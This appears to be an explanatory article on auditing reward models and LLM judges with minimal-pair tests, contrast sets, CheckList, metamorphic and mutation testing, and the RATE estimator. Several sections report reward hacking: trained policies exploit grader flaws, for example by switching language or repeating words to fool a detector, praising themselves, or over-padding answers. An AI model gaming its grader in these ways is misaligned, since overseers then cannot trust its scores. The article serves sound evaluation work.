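# Minimal-pair test suites for auditing reward models and graders

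## What is a minimal-pair test of a grader?

Developers of large language models (LLMs) rely on automatic graders to score or rank a model's answers so that no person has to read each one. A minimal-pair test checks a grader by giving it two answers to the same prompt that differ in one specified way, then comparing the scores. The score should fall if the difference is an added fault and stay the same if the difference should not matter. A suite is a collection of these pairs. The idea comes from older ways of testing language software with controlled edits.

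A school arithmetic question might ask when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:10 and the journey takes 95 minutes. A correct answer is "The train arrives at 15:45." Changing one digit to give 15:35 makes the answer wrong, though it looks just as good. Writing 3:45 pm instead of 15:45 keeps it correct. A grader of correctness should score 15:35 below 15:45 and give 15:45 and 3:45 pm the same score. Some graders don't, and how much that matters depends on how developers use the scores.

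### Graders and their uses

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. Four kinds of grader are widely used.

A reward model is a language model that outputs a number in place of text. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person, or another AI, has marked the better one. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability of preference:

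$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the reward. Training adjusts $r$ until the formula gives high probability to the preferences in the data. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would not change the probabilities. A reward of 2.1 is therefore informative mainly in comparison with the reward for another answer to the same prompt, such as 0.4. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) cites two 2022 projects, InstructGPT and HH-RLHF, as examples of this design. Both trained a reward model on human preferences and used its output for reinforcement learning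 from human feedback.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two. Its scores tend to be coarser than a reward model's. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) compared graders on pairs of programs, one correct and one buggy. The reward model's decimal scores never tied, while the judges' whole-number scores tied on up to a fifth of the pairs.

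A rubric grader is an LLM judge that decides whether an answer meets each of a list of written, weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for medical questions in which the score is the summed weight of the criteria met, divided by the total positive weight. Criteria that describe things an answer should not do have negative weights, so meeting them lowers the score.

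The fourth kind is the verifier, usually a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The term is used loosely, and Plesner and colleagues also apply it to the language model that applies a rubric.

These scores matter most in reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt, and the grader scores each one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

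A grader can also pick the best of several answers without any training. *HERALD* (2026), an audit of rewards for question answering from retrieved documents, selects the top answer under each reward from eight saved answers per question. In benchmarks, the grader's verdict is the published result. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, passes a solution only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) adds two less visible uses of judges: filtering training data and providing scores that inform decisions about which models and prompts to deploy.

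### How a grader's fault reaches the policy

Suppose the policy answers the train question four times, with 15:45, 15:45, 15:35 and 13:00. An accurate verifier gives 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO assigns +1 to each correct answer and −1 to each wrong one. If the verifier instead has a tolerance of ten minutes, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the first three answers each get about +0.58. Training then reinforces 15:35 as strongly as 15:45. Once the policy reliably lands within ten minutes, every answer gets 1 and every difference from the average is zero, so training can no longer teach the policy to do the exact sum.

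Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small open models to add decimal numbers, using a verifier that accepted any answer within a set relative error. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and true accuracy levelled off below what an accurate verifier achieved. They then halved the accepted range and placed it entirely on one side of the right answer. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse model, apparently because it pushed the model towards estimates that were consistently too high or too low.

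Random errors did much less harm in the same experiments, and moderate amounts mainly slowed learning. A policy can learn to cause an error only if the error depends on something in the answer. Gupta and Joshi found the same difference between random and systematic errors in their survey of 58 studies. In one run they report, a model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards, but another model collapsed at 30%.

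This failure is generally called reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which raising an imperfect proxy reward lowers the true objective. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly broader definition. It models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines hacking as the bias growing while true quality falls or stays the same.

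Their experiment is good causal evidence because they introduced the bias themselves. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an LLM judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise of itself, and trained a small model on the resulting scores. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of their eight settings. In the other two, the model never learned the feature, which they tentatively attribute to its rarity in the model's answers. A flaw in a grader therefore doesn't always lead to hacking, because the policy has to produce the rewarded feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

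A fault can also spread without being rewarded itself, if the grader doesn't penalize it and it accompanies something the grader does reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that about 90% of the weight in the rubrics they studied rewarded an answer for containing something. After training on medical questions with a strong rubric grader, judges working without the rubric rated the policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the rubrics' imbalance a plausible explanation, but they did not test it by retraining with balanced rubrics.

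Commercial models have the problem as well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company compared outputs for the same task with and without the two words, and found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. By then the habit had spread to conversations that did not use that personality. The comparison was close to a minimal-pair test, but it came several releases late, and the outputs presumably differed in other ways too.

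### Defect pairs and invariance pairs

The two answers in a minimal pair differ in only one way. In a defect pair, one answer contains an added fault, such as giving the time as 15:35 instead of 15:45, so it should score lower. In an invariance pair, the difference should not matter, such as writing 3:45 pm instead of 15:45, so both answers should get the same score. The table shows invented scores for four graders. Any kind of grader could show any of the four patterns.

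| Invented grader | 15:45 (sound) | 15:35 (defect) | 3:45 pm (invariance) | Defect pair | Invariance pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | pass | pass |
| LLM judge, 1 to 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | fail | pass |
| Verifier that matches exact text | 1 | 0 | 0 | pass | fail |
| Rubric grader, 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | fail | fail |

The reward model's margin on the defect pair (the sound answer's score minus the altered one's) is 1.7, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to an 85% preference for the right time. Its margin on the invariance pair is 0.1, a 52% preference, which is close enough to 50% to count as no change. The LLM judge gives a fluent sentence 9 whatever time is in it. The rubric grader gives three points for stating an arrival time and one for using the same 24-hour clock as the question. Even if the language model behind it applies both criteria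 perfectly, the wrong time, 15:35, loses no points because neither criterion covers whether the time is right.

A minimal-pair test supports a narrow causal claim. Suppose a judge gives 8 to a three-paragraph solution ending in 15:45 and 5 to a bare "15:35". The gap might come from the length, the working, the tone or the error, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which. In the defect pair, only one digit differs, so a change in score can be attributed to that digit.

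This holds only if the test allows for noise and the edit changes nothing but the intended attribute. An LLM judge may score the same text differently on two occasions, so Ludwick and Hsiao write their expected relations with a tolerance for noise. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), who test reward models with pairs of this type in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, warn that changing one attribute can bring correlated changes with it. If the train answer showed its working, "14:10 plus 95 minutes is 15:45", and the tester altered only the final line, the answer would be both wrong and self-contradictory. A lower score might then be a response to the contradiction rather than to the error.

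Whether an edit is a defect depends on what the grader is supposed to measure. Ludwick and Hsiao point out that formatting may be irrelevant to a grader of faithfulness but directly relevant to a grader of professionalism. If the question had asked for the 24-hour clock, 3:45 pm would be a defect and the rubric grader's 0.75 would be correct. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it is a defect. The wrong time, 15:35, is one character away from the sound answer, 15:45, while 3:45 pm is five edits away, so a grader that scored answers by textual similarity to "15:45" would rank the wrong time above the right one.

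### Why a suite needs both kinds

A grader that marks down every edited answer passes all the defect pairs. The text-matching verifier in the table comes close to this. It rejects 15:35, but it would also reject anything that is not literally "15:45", and only the invariance pair reveals that. Such strictness can cause problems in training. When Egashira and colleagues made a verifier reject every answer written in English, even correct ones, one of their models learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese, and the other filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector.

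The opposite degenerate case is a grader whose score never changes, which passes every invariance pair. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found real judges that lean this way. Seven LLM judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, before and after small edits. The judges were set so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. On average 94.5% did, so the judges would have scored very well on a suite made up only of invariance pairs. But when an edit changed the correct verdict, only 31.9% of the judges' verdicts changed.

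Other suites include only edits that should change the grade. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tests whether graders respond when an answer loses factual accuracy, and identifies fact-preserving edits as the natural next control. Without them, a grader could score high on such a suite either because it is accurate or because it reacts to any edit.

A grader can miss many violations and still raise few false alarms. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) edited records of AI agents at work, inserting violations into one set of sixteen and correcting another sixteen to meet the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 15 of the corrected records correctly but only 11 of those with inserted violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 12 and 14 correctly, respectively. Each judge's two results average 81%, which hides that Claude's errors were mostly misses and Gemini's were mostly false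 alarms. The corrected records are not strictly invariance pairs, since the right verdict could change, and sixteen cases are too few to rank the two judges.

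## How do contrast sets, counterfactual pairs and perturbation tests differ?

Linguists call two words, such as "bat" and "pat", a minimal pair if they differ in one sound and in meaning. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) adapted the idea to test language models, and software engineers developed related methods for testing programs. Five of these methods matter for graders: contrast sets, counterfactually augmented data, CheckList, metamorphic testing and mutation testing. They differ mainly in what the tester has to know about the right answer. All except mutation testing, which was about evaluators from the start, began as ways to test or train systems that do a task.

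### Contrast sets

Training and test examples usually come from the same source, so they share accidental patterns. In SNLI, a dataset in which models decide whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where the second sentence follows from the first. A model can score higher on the test set by learning such patterns. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a dataset's creators slightly edit some of its test examples, usually in ways that change the correct answer.

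Their definition starts from the decision boundary, which divides all possible inputs according to their correct labels. Around one test example $x$, the local decision boundary is the set of nearby inputs together with their correct labels:

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

Here $x'$ is a nearby input, $y'$ is its correct label, $d$ measures the distance between two inputs, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on what counts as near. A contrast set is any sample from this collection, usually of inputs whose labels differ from that of $x$. For text, the number of changed characters is a poor choice of $d$, so Gardner and colleagues relied on experts to judge which edits were small.

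The experts were NLP researchers who knew the datasets well and in most cases had created them. They chose the phenomena that each dataset was supposed to test and edited examples accordingly. For example, in a dataset about the order of events, one edit replaced "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" with "before she was picked", which reverses the order. The experts didn't look at a model's outputs while editing, so that the edits would not target one model's quirks. Most examples took one to three minutes each, but those for grammatical parsing took about 15.

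The models, which were at or near the best of their time, scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the contrast sets across all ten datasets. The language model BERT's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and the score of a model for numerical reading comprehension fell from 79.9 to 54.2. Contrast consistency, the share of sets that a model gets entirely right, was even lower.

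Researchers who had not written the edited examples took four of the tests to check whether the edits had made them harder. On three tests, their scores fell by only 0.4, 1.2 and 3.0 points, so difficulty explains little of the models' losses there. On the fourth, a reading test called Quoref, the researchers lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so harder questions could account for a good part of the model's loss.

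### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, also collected edits that change the correct label. They paid crowd workers to write the edits, mainly for use as training data. Each worker had to revise a film review so that the opposite label became correct, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. One worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" in a comment about a scene and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every revised review and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam.

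A text rarely has just one smallest edit. Two workers revised each review, and both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either changed. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example. If two children are eating pizza, a true description becomes false when "eating" becomes "drinking" or when "two" becomes "three". They found that training on one type of edit can make a model worse at handling others.

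Kaushik and colleagues also used the revised reviews as a test. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on the original reviews scored 80% on originals and 51% on revised ones, no better than guessing. When trained on revised reviews instead, it scored 91% on those and 58% on the originals, so each version had learned patterns specific to its own training data. BERT, trained on 19,000 original reviews, lost only 4.9 points on the crowd workers' edits. A similarly accurate BERT model lost about twice as much on the experts' edits in the contrast-set study, which used reviews from the same collection. The two set-ups were not identical, but the difference fits Gardner and colleagues' advice to have experts write the edits.

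For pairs of sentences, Kaushik and colleagues asked workers to edit one sentence and leave the other unchanged. The unchanged sentence then appears several times with different correct labels, so a model that reads only that sentence can't do well. The same method is useful for graders. Changing the train journey in the prompt from 95 minutes to 85 makes 15:35 the right answer instead of 15:45. A grader that scores one of these answers higher whatever the question will get one version right and the other wrong. Unlike an ordinary minimal pair, this test changes the prompt as well.

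### CheckList

Contrast sets and counterfactual pairs both depend on someone knowing the correct label after the edit. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, removes that requirement for some of its tests. It is a grid for planning tests. The rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and the columns are three types of test:

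- A **minimum functionality test** uses simple examples with known labels, much like a unit test in software. A sentiment model should classify "I didn't love the food" as negative. Templates with slots for the verb and the noun produce many such sentences at once.
- An **invariance test** makes a change that should not affect the output. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline should leave the sentiment the same.
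- A **directional expectation test** makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a message should not make its sentiment more positive.

The invariance and directional tests in these examples work on unlabelled messages because they compare the model's two outputs with each other. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only when a score moved by more than 0.1.

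Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of the cases in one negation test. It changed its prediction for 20.8% of messages when only a location changed, and it rated 34.6% of messages more positively after a negative phrase was added. Microsoft's team tried the method on its own sentiment service for about five hours and found many bugs it had not known about, even though the service had already been tested extensively.

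Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing. Those with a list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The groups had only six people each, but most of the benefit seems to have come from being told what to look for. Templates helped people write far more cases per test but find only slightly more bugs.

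All these results date from 2019 and 2020 and describe small classifiers and the commercial services of the time, but later models also showed a gap between accuracy and consistency. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on families of reworded logic questions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, which newer models have since replaced, both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly. However, GPT-5.4 was consistent across only 86.6% of the families, and GPT-5.4-mini across only 60.3%. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4% and left GPT-5.4's unchanged.

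### Metamorphic testing

Ribeiro and colleagues took their invariance and directional tests from metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose outputs are hard to check. Software testers call whatever tells them the correct output an "oracle", and often they don't have one. Suppose a program finds the shortest route through a large network. A tester can easily confirm that the route exists, but confirming that no shorter one exists may be as hard as the original problem.

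Metamorphic testing gets round this by running the program again on a related input and checking a relation between the outputs. If every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the shortest distance from $y$ to $x$. And if the shortest route passes through a point $v$, the two parts must add up to the whole:

$$D(x,y) = D(x,v) + D(v,y)$$

If a relation fails, the program has a fault, even if the tester doesn't know which output is wrong. In one example, a program with a faulty update rule gave a distance of 34 for a journey. Running the journey in reverse and running its two parts separately exposed the fault.

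Satisfying a relation proves much less, because a program that always returned 34 would pass the reversal test every time. Only the sum test would reveal the error, since 34 plus 34 is 68, not 34.

Language models have the same shortage of oracles, because labelled data exist for only some of the tasks people give them. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) applied 36 metamorphic relations to three LLMs in about 560,000 tests.

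### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how good a program's tests are. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace it to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton. The tester makes a small change to a working program to produce a mutant. The rule for making the change, called a mutation operator, corresponds to a perturbation operator in a grader suite. The tester then runs the program's tests on the mutant. If any test gives a different result than it did on the original program, the mutant is killed. Otherwise, it survives.

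In one of Jia and Harman's examples, a program checks whether two numbers are both positive. The mutant replaces "and" with "or", so it checks whether at least one of them is. The mutant survives a test with 2 and 3, because both programs return true, but a test with 2 and −1 kills it, because only the mutant returns true. A surviving mutant therefore points to a missing test.

Some mutants can never be killed, because they behave exactly like the original program. Jia and Harman exclude these equivalent mutants from the mutation score:

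$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

In practice the exclusion is difficult, since no algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant.

The method rests on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that real programs are usually correct or nearly so, so small planted faults resemble real ones. The coupling effect holds that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. In one study that Jia and Harman describe, tests written to kill mutants with one change also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) calls the evidence for the coupling effect strong and the evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis inconclusive.

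Neither assumption is safe for graders. A policy in training is unlike a competent programmer because training pushes it towards whatever scores well, which may look nothing like a sound answer with one mistake. Better mutants can help somewhat. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, had LLMs write mutants modelled on real bugs and checked whether the tests that expose a real bug also detect the mutants. Their method scored 92.6% on this measure, compared with 57.9% for an earlier LLM-based method. But they had a large collection of past bugs to learn from, and no such collection exists for a new kind of reward hacking.

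### Applying the methods to graders

A model that answers the train question receives only the question. A grader also receives an answer, so the tester can edit the answer as well as the question. The table applies each method to both.

| Method | Testing a model or program | Testing a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | An expert shortens the journey to 85 minutes. The model should now answer 15:35. | An expert changes the answer from 15:45 to 15:35. The score should fall. |
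| Counterfactual pair | A crowd worker makes the smallest edit to the question that makes 15:35 correct. | A crowd worker makes the smallest edit that turns the sound answer into a wrong one. |
| CheckList: minimum functionality | For a one-hour journey, the model should answer 15:10. | "I don't know" should get a failing score. |
| CheckList: invariance | The question gives the departure as 2:10 pm. The arrival time should not change. | The answer gives the arrival as 3:45 pm. The score should not change. |
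| CheckList: directional expectation | The journey gets longer. The arrival should get later. | The answer loses its arrival time. The score should fall. |
| Metamorphic relation | The train leaves ten minutes later. The arrival should move by ten minutes, whatever it was. | An answer of unknown quality gains an error. Its score should fall, whatever it was. |
| Mutation | A program for arrival times subtracts the journey time instead of adding it. Its tests should fail. | The answer 15:35 is the mutant. A lower score kills it. |

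A verifier that accepts or rejects answers has a correct output for each one, so contrast sets carry over to it almost unchanged. A reward model doesn't. Nobody can say whether "The train arrives at 15:45" deserves 2.1 or 3.0, but a tester can say that 15:35 deserves less. The expected result becomes an ordering of two scores, or approximate equality if the edit should not matter:

$$s(\text{faulty}) < s(\text{sound}), \qquad |s(\text{reworded}) - s(\text{sound})| \le \varepsilon$$

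Here $s$ is the grader's score and $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for noise. The tester no longer needs to know the right score but still has to know how the edit should change it. The same edit can even require opposite orderings under two criteria. In Ludwick and Hsiao's example, adding a relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision and may raise its score for coverage.

The errors a test catches also depend on the exact relation it requires between the scores. One of Ludwick and Hsiao's tests adds a belittling remark without swear words to a neutral text and requires that the toxicity score not fall by more than $\varepsilon$. A judge that missed the insult and repeated its first score would pass this test, but it would fail if the test required the score to rise.

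Researchers tested automatic metrics for generated text this way before LLM judges became common. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) describes 34 templates for damaging a text in one respect, such as deleting common words like "the" to make it less fluent. A metric that measures fluency should give the damaged text a lower score. According to *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), the metrics of the time failed many of these simple tests and disagreed with human scores.

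Mutation testing needs the least adaptation, because a test suite that scores model-written code is already a grader. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), an LLM receives a programming problem and a correct solution, and writes a faulty version of the solution. If the faulty version passes the problem's basic tests but fails the larger set in EvalPlus, a benchmark for generated code, the basic tests have a gap, and a policy trained on them could earn full reward for code with the same fault.

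Equivalent mutants, which are altered programs that behave the same as the original, are a nuisance in software testing but useful for auditing graders. Ordinary tests check only what a program does, so they cannot distinguish an equivalent mutant from the original. An LLM judge or reward model reads the text itself, so it may react to a difference that has no effect. For example, the answer 3:45 pm is an equivalent mutant of 15:45, and the two form an invariance pair.

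*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong without such pairs. The researchers had LLM judges compare software design diagrams with written descriptions and list any problems. They made 547 faulty diagrams using 11 operators, such as removing a component or adding one from an unrelated field. They counted a fault as detected if one of the judge's complaints was close enough in meaning to a description of that fault. Across three LLMs and two prompts, the judges detected 82.4% of the faults. The detection rate ranged from 62.3% for a missing attribute to 97.8% for an attribute from an unrelated field, so a suite with many of the easy faults would overstate how well a judge finds faults.

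A judge can also kill mutants by reporting problems everywhere. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex look about equally good by kill rate alone, at 86.6% and 87.1%. But when human annotators checked the problems the judges reported in ten unaltered diagrams, they upheld only 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3-Codex's.

Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult mutants by hand and found that in 10 of them, the edit meant to plant a fault had done little harm to the diagram. They kept these mutants in the suite, so a judge would lose marks for correctly reporting no problem.

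## How do you make two answers that differ in only one defect?

Most edits to a text change something besides their target. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) planted flaws in scientific papers to test programs that write peer reviews. They required each edit to be relevant (it damages the quality under test) and minimal (it leaves everything else alone), and to keep the paper plausible. They also required the edits as a set to be diverse.

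These aims can conflict even in a short answer. Suppose the sound answer to the train question is "14:10 plus 95 minutes is 15:45, so the train arrives at 15:45." The table shows invented results from three ways of inserting a wrong arrival time.

| Editor | Faulty answer | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: move the last time ten minutes earlier | 14:10 plus 95 minutes is 15:45, so the train arrives at 15:35. | The answer contradicts itself. |
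| Language model told to make a minimal rewrite | If you add 95 minutes to 14:10, you get 15:35, so the train should arrive at around 15:35. | The answer is longer and sounds less certain. |
| Human editor | 14:10 plus 95 minutes is 15:35, so the train arrives at 15:35. | None in this pair, but an editor who always makes the same slip produces a narrow suite. |

### Fixed rules

A rule applied by a program gives the most control over what changes. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, started from 400 correct Python functions and had a program alter one or two details in each, such as a comparison sign, the end of a list slice or the sort order. They kept an altered function only if it failed the original tests. Changing a single token, such as a symbol or name, fixes about half of these faults, and no repair changes more than two lines. Zhu and colleagues preferred rules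 to bugs written by a language model because rules let them know the exact size and location of every fault. They built the set to study how models repair code, but each correct function and its altered version would also make a defect pair for a grader.

For code, running the tests confirms that the edit did harm. Ordinary prose has no such tests, so a rule that changes a number in an essay may change an important one or an incidental one. A rule that deletes words keeps the length and tone almost constant but can leave a broken sentence, and a grader may then react to the grammar instead of the missing content. Rules suit text with a formal structure, such as code, arithmetic and formatting. They work much less well for a fault like overclaiming, which depends on what the evidence in the rest of the text supports.

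### Rewrites by a language model

Dycke and Gurevych used a language model to create faults of that kind in stages. The model first extracts a paper's results, the conclusions drawn from them and the main findings. It alters one of these so that the evidence no longer supports the claim, then edits the passages where that item appears. For example, one paper reported that its system outperformed text-only baselines and earlier speech models, and the edited version claims that it outperforms all existing models. Another model call checks whether the edited paper meets the four requirements. If it doesn't, the process starts again with a different finding.

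Language models don't reliably keep edits small on their own, so it helps to plan the fault separately. Zhu and colleagues gave models a function with an error that a one-line change would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and other code that none of the tests required. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess edit, roughly the share of the code changed beyond the necessary fix, was 0.195. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced it to 0.131. These models were repairing faults, not planting them, but improving nearby text would spoil a minimal pair in either case.

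Wang and colleagues used a stricter prompt to create pairs for testing reward models. They instructed the rewriter to keep the answer's length, style and tone, and to leave existing mistakes alone unless the edit required changing them. They then had a model check whether each rewrite showed the intended attribute. The success rate ranged from 77.3% to 99.9%, depending on the attribute. It was lowest for replacing short, punchy lines with long ones, perhaps because that edit conflicts with the instruction to preserve length.

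Wang and colleagues also showed a model pairs of original and rewritten answers and asked it to name the attribute that differed. It usually named the right one. That is good evidence that the intended change was the most noticeable difference, but smaller differences could remain.

Insisting on a very small edit can make the edit fail. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. On data about people's incomes, they succeeded 97% of the time when they could make any change, but only 36% of the time when they had to make the smallest one. Planting a specified error is easier, since the rewriter doesn't have to predict its own behaviour. But a rewriter told to change little may still make an edit that doesn't introduce an error.

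Showing the rewriter where to edit seems to help. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of adding or removing a trait, using 50 pairs of answers. GPT-5-mini rewrote the answers and rated the results from 1 to 10. With a plain instruction, the rewrites averaged 9.38 for adding a trait and 7.97 for removing one. When a model first picked out the passages that showed the trait, the averages rose to 9.60 and 9.32. A model may overrate its own work, but GPT-4.1-mini gave similar ratings, which also improved mainly for removal. Some of the gain may come from another step in the method, which discards traits that don't clearly distinguish the two answers.

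### Human editors

People can plant faults that depend on meaning, and they can notice when an edit hasn't worked. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with those of ChatGPT and two smaller models. The people and models edited sexist or hateful messages to make them harmless with as little change as possible. For hate speech, some edits instead made harmless messages hateful. Classifiers trained on the human edits generally did better on new data than those trained on any one model's edits, with ChatGPT's a close second. The automatic edits often changed too little to alter the correct label. For example, Polyjuice, one of the smaller models, turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into "I do not like female managers teachers", which is still sexist and no longer grammatical.

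Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so this ranking is probably out of date. Sen and colleagues' advice that people should check the labels of automatic edits still applies.

Human editors also tend to repeat a few simple edits. *CORE* (2022) reports that people editing one of two sentences to change the logical relation between them often just added a negation or swapped a word for its opposite. They did this less often if they first saw related sentences to borrow from. A grader that reacts to the word "not" could do well on a suite full of such edits. Writing edits by hand is also slow, so human time may be better spent on checking generated ones. Ludwick and Hsiao note that all 2,400 generated edits in FBI, a suite for LLM judges, were checked by hand.

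### RATE: rewriting the answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) accept that a rewriter will make unwanted changes, and they try to cancel those changes out. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), measures how much an attribute, such as a positive tone, affects a reward model's score.

In one of their tests, they added typos to a film review beginning "It was great to see", and a reward model scored it −7.6. They then asked GPT-4o to make the review start with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the review with typos to this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, and comparing them gives the sensible answer that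 the first letter has no effect.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Label each answer according to whether it has the attribute.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have the model rewrite that new version to reverse the attribute again.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
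5. Average the differences over many answers.

Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_{\text{once}}$ and $y_{\text{twice}}$ be the answer after one rewrite and after two. If the original answer has the attribute, the estimated effect for that answer is:

$$\delta = R(x, y_{\text{twice}}) - R(x, y_{\text{once}})$$

If the original lacks it, the first rewrite adds the attribute and the second removes it:

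$$\delta = R(x, y_{\text{once}}) - R(x, y_{\text{twice}})$$

Neither formula uses the original answer's score. Reber and colleagues average the two groups separately, because an attribute may matter more in answers that already have it than in those that don't. The overall estimate weights each group's average by the number of answers in that group.

Suppose a reward model gives 4.0 to a confident answer to the train question. A rewriter makes the tone less confident but also cuts some of the working, and the score falls to 3.0. The rewriter is then asked to restore the confidence and does so without restoring the working, and the score rises to 3.3. The naive estimate of the effect of confidence compares the original with the first rewrite, giving 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0. RATE compares the two rewrites, giving 3.3 − 3.0 = 0.3. The remaining 0.7 comes from the lost working.

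This correction depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend, on average, on whether it is adding or removing the attribute. The second is that these changes raise or lower the reward by an amount that doesn't depend on the attribute. The reward then splits into two parts, $R = a + b$, where $a$ depends on the attribute and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, and $b$ depends on the details that the rewriter tends to alter. The two comparisons become:

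$$\text{original vs. rewrite} = (a_1 - a_0) + (b_{\text{original}} - b_{\text{rewritten}})$$

$$\text{rewrite vs. rewrite} = (a_1 - a_0) + (b_{\text{rewritten}} - b'_{\text{rewritten}})$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the values of $a$ with and without the attribute, and the prime marks the other rewrite. In the train example, the first line is 0.3 + 0.7. In the second line, the two $b$ terms have the same average, so they cancel over many answers. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is then correct on average, and that its typical error over $n$ answers shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, if the answers are a random sample and the reward has a limited range.

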